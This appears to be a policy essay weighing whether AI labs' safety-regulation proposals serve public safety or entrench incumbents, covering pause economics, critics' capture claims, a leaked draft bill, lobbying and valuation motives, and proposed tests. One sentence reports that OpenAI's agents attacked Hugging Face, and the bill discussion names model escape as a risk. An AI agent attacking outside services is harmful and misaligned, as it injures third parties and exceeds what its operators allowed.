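The arithmetic partly supports him. Doctorow puts the best Chinese open models four months behind the American frontier. If a leader had to wait two months before using each new model in its research, and the follower did not, two waits could close the gap. The gap should shrink by less than four months, however, because the leader's other research would continue and a follower that copies the leader would have less to copy.

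This depends on exempting followers. If every company above a fixed threshold has to wait, a challenger that crosses it waits too, and the leader keeps its advantage. A rule that delays only public release could even widen the gap, because the leader could use its new model internally to build the next one while competitors could not study it.

Doctorow's objection is economic. He argues that AI companies cannot recover their costs because customers leave as soon as a rival releases something better, so each company has to keep spending. He says the only way to stop would be "a non-aggression pact", which antitrust law forbids, and that safety gives the companies a respectable reason to ask for permission to make one. It is a good argument, and it explains why a company might want to slow down even if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

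But the same low switching costs make a pause dangerous for the companies that observe it. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped while Meta and Chinese developers continued, their customers could easily leave. The pact would benefit the two companies only if it also bound those competitors. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the industry could form such a cartel, because Zuckerberg wants no part of it and technology executives are too competitive. A law that imposed the same pause on everyone would remove that difficulty, so whom a pause protects depends more on which companies it covers than on how long it lasts.

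### The case that this is capture

The accusation became prominent in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Washington Examiner added that Anthropic was trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports.

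Gomez makes a more careful version of the argument in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026). He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, and calls the plan "a cartel by any other name". Besides the credit rating agencies, he cites the European car industry, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complicated and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. Safety was a real concern there too, but the exemption also gave manufacturers power over independent garages.

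Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But he objects that Amodei has offered "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. Noah's advice is "don't let's leave the solution to Anthropic and Open AI".

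On 16 October Politico gave Anthropic's critics better evidence than they had in September by publishing a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

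Anthropic said the draft represented its June framework, but the power to block looks narrower. In June the company had suggested an agency could also act if an evaluation was missing, rushed or biased. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. If the government can already use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, a law that allowed intervention only in extreme cases could protect the company from the government.

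This is the strongest evidence of capture so far, and it points to weak rules rather than barriers to entry. Sacks accused Anthropic of burdening its competitors, while Hashim accused it of sparing itself. A company could do both, though a single clause rarely has both effects.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered more fully in his August post, writing that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 exempts small companies, and the testing process he supports is stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. He also argued that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because the best models need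 so much computing power, but said fair institutions can restrain the companies that hold this power.

The exemptions are a good reply to Sacks, since a start-up with $10 million in revenue has almost no obligations under SB 53. They are a weaker reply to Gomez, whose concern is who writes the standards, and they do not help a challenger that has just crossed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for aiming the law at large developers instead of individual models because the risks change too quickly for model-by-model rules to keep up. A revenue test can therefore make sense even to someone who does not care about competition.

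The companies also point to sacrifices they have made. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed its next model, and Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check how much it gave up, and a short pause after an embarrassing incident may also be good business. But a company interested only in profit would probably not have told its competitors that it was starting six weeks late.

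Support for state laws and liability is more persuasive. Anthropic backed all three state laws, and Amodei wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with the rules. Lawyers for injured people would welcome both. The October draft weakens this defence because it would have overridden some state laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later Amodei was asking for a federal floor and a power to stop training. That could mean that Karpf was right about how easily the proposals change, or that public criticism improved them.

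A proposal can also serve the interests of those making it and still be worth adopting. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common system of standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer after adding government and civil society to the process and making the results enforceable. This seems sensible because the companies' interest in common rules gives them a reason to take part, and the changes make it harder for them to write the rules in their own favor.

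If legislators waited for a proposal from someone with no stake in the outcome, they would learn more about the technology, but the industry would grow richer and harder to regulate in the meantime.

### Lobbying, elections and share listings

Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with about $26 million at Meta, which also has large businesses outside AI. Election spending was larger and supported both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports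 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman personally funded a campaign against the RAISE Act's author, which would be odd if he thought such laws protected OpenAI. But his donation is poor evidence of the company's view in 2026, because the money was his own and OpenAI adopted the act as a model only after New York had weakened it. The donation does show that people at the top of the industry were spending heavily to prevent rules as well as to get them.

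The planned share listings create a much larger financial motive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its spring funding round, according to Evans, and by September it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If favourable rules raised that value by just 1%, its owners would gain $9.65 billion, more than 480 times a $20 million annual compliance bill. Researchers at Fudan University read Amodei's June essay partly as a message to investors that Anthropic was ahead on compliance. The company also had profits to protect for the first time. R&D World reported that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter.

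The same valuation gives Anthropic a reason to avoid strict rules, since a law that stopped a training run might cost the company's owners far more than 1%. Because the listing could explain Anthropic's support for regulation, the weakness of its October draft or both, it is not much use for judging either.

Most others in the argument also have something at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone. When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in it. Ignoring everyone with an interest would leave very few people who know how the technology works, so it is more useful to check whom each proposal's clauses bind.

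### How to tell whom the rules protect

The first thing to watch is where the threshold is set and how it changes. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities will sometimes cover a small company and sometimes free a large one from its duties. It would be more suspicious if each revision covered the latest challenger while the leaders' existing models stayed exempt. Regulators could make this easy to check by publishing a list of covered companies after every change and explaining why they made the change.

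A standards body can invite open-source developers and hospitals to every meeting and still let three labs decide. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can together adopt a test that everyone else opposes, or block one that everyone else wants, the body protects them whatever its charter says. Its voting record will therefore be better evidence of who controls it than its list of directors.

Fees are the easiest sign to measure. A flat fee of $20 million would take 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would take $250,000 from that company and $23.5 million from one with Anthropic's sales. The leading companies can afford either, so if they insist on the flat fee, it is fair to ask why. The fund should also pay evaluators the same amount whether or not they approve a model.

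The motive for a strict rule on open-weight models is harder to judge, because these models cannot be recalled once released and the rule could be a sincere attempt to protect the public. A regulator with that aim would assess how much harm a particular model could do and compare it with the harm possible from models people can already download. A regulator protecting incumbents would be more likely to require something an open developer cannot provide, such as monitoring every user, even for a model far behind the frontier.

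The most telling sign would be a refusal, because a regulator or standards body that can block models should eventually block one from a company that helped set it up. A first year without refusals would prove little. Suppose the leading companies submit ten models a year and each has a 10% chance of deserving refusal. Even a strict regulator would have about a 35% chance of refusing none in the first year, but only about a 4% chance of refusing none in three years.

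Developers may also fix or withdraw a model when they hear that it is going to fail, so the regulator should publish the delays and changes it demands as well as its formal refusals. It should publish the same figures for newcomers, and compare their models with established companies' models that had similar test results, because a new company may have worse safeguards. The Civil Aeronautics Board went 40 years without admitting a new trunk airline. If the AI regulator published these figures, people could spot a similar pattern within about three years.
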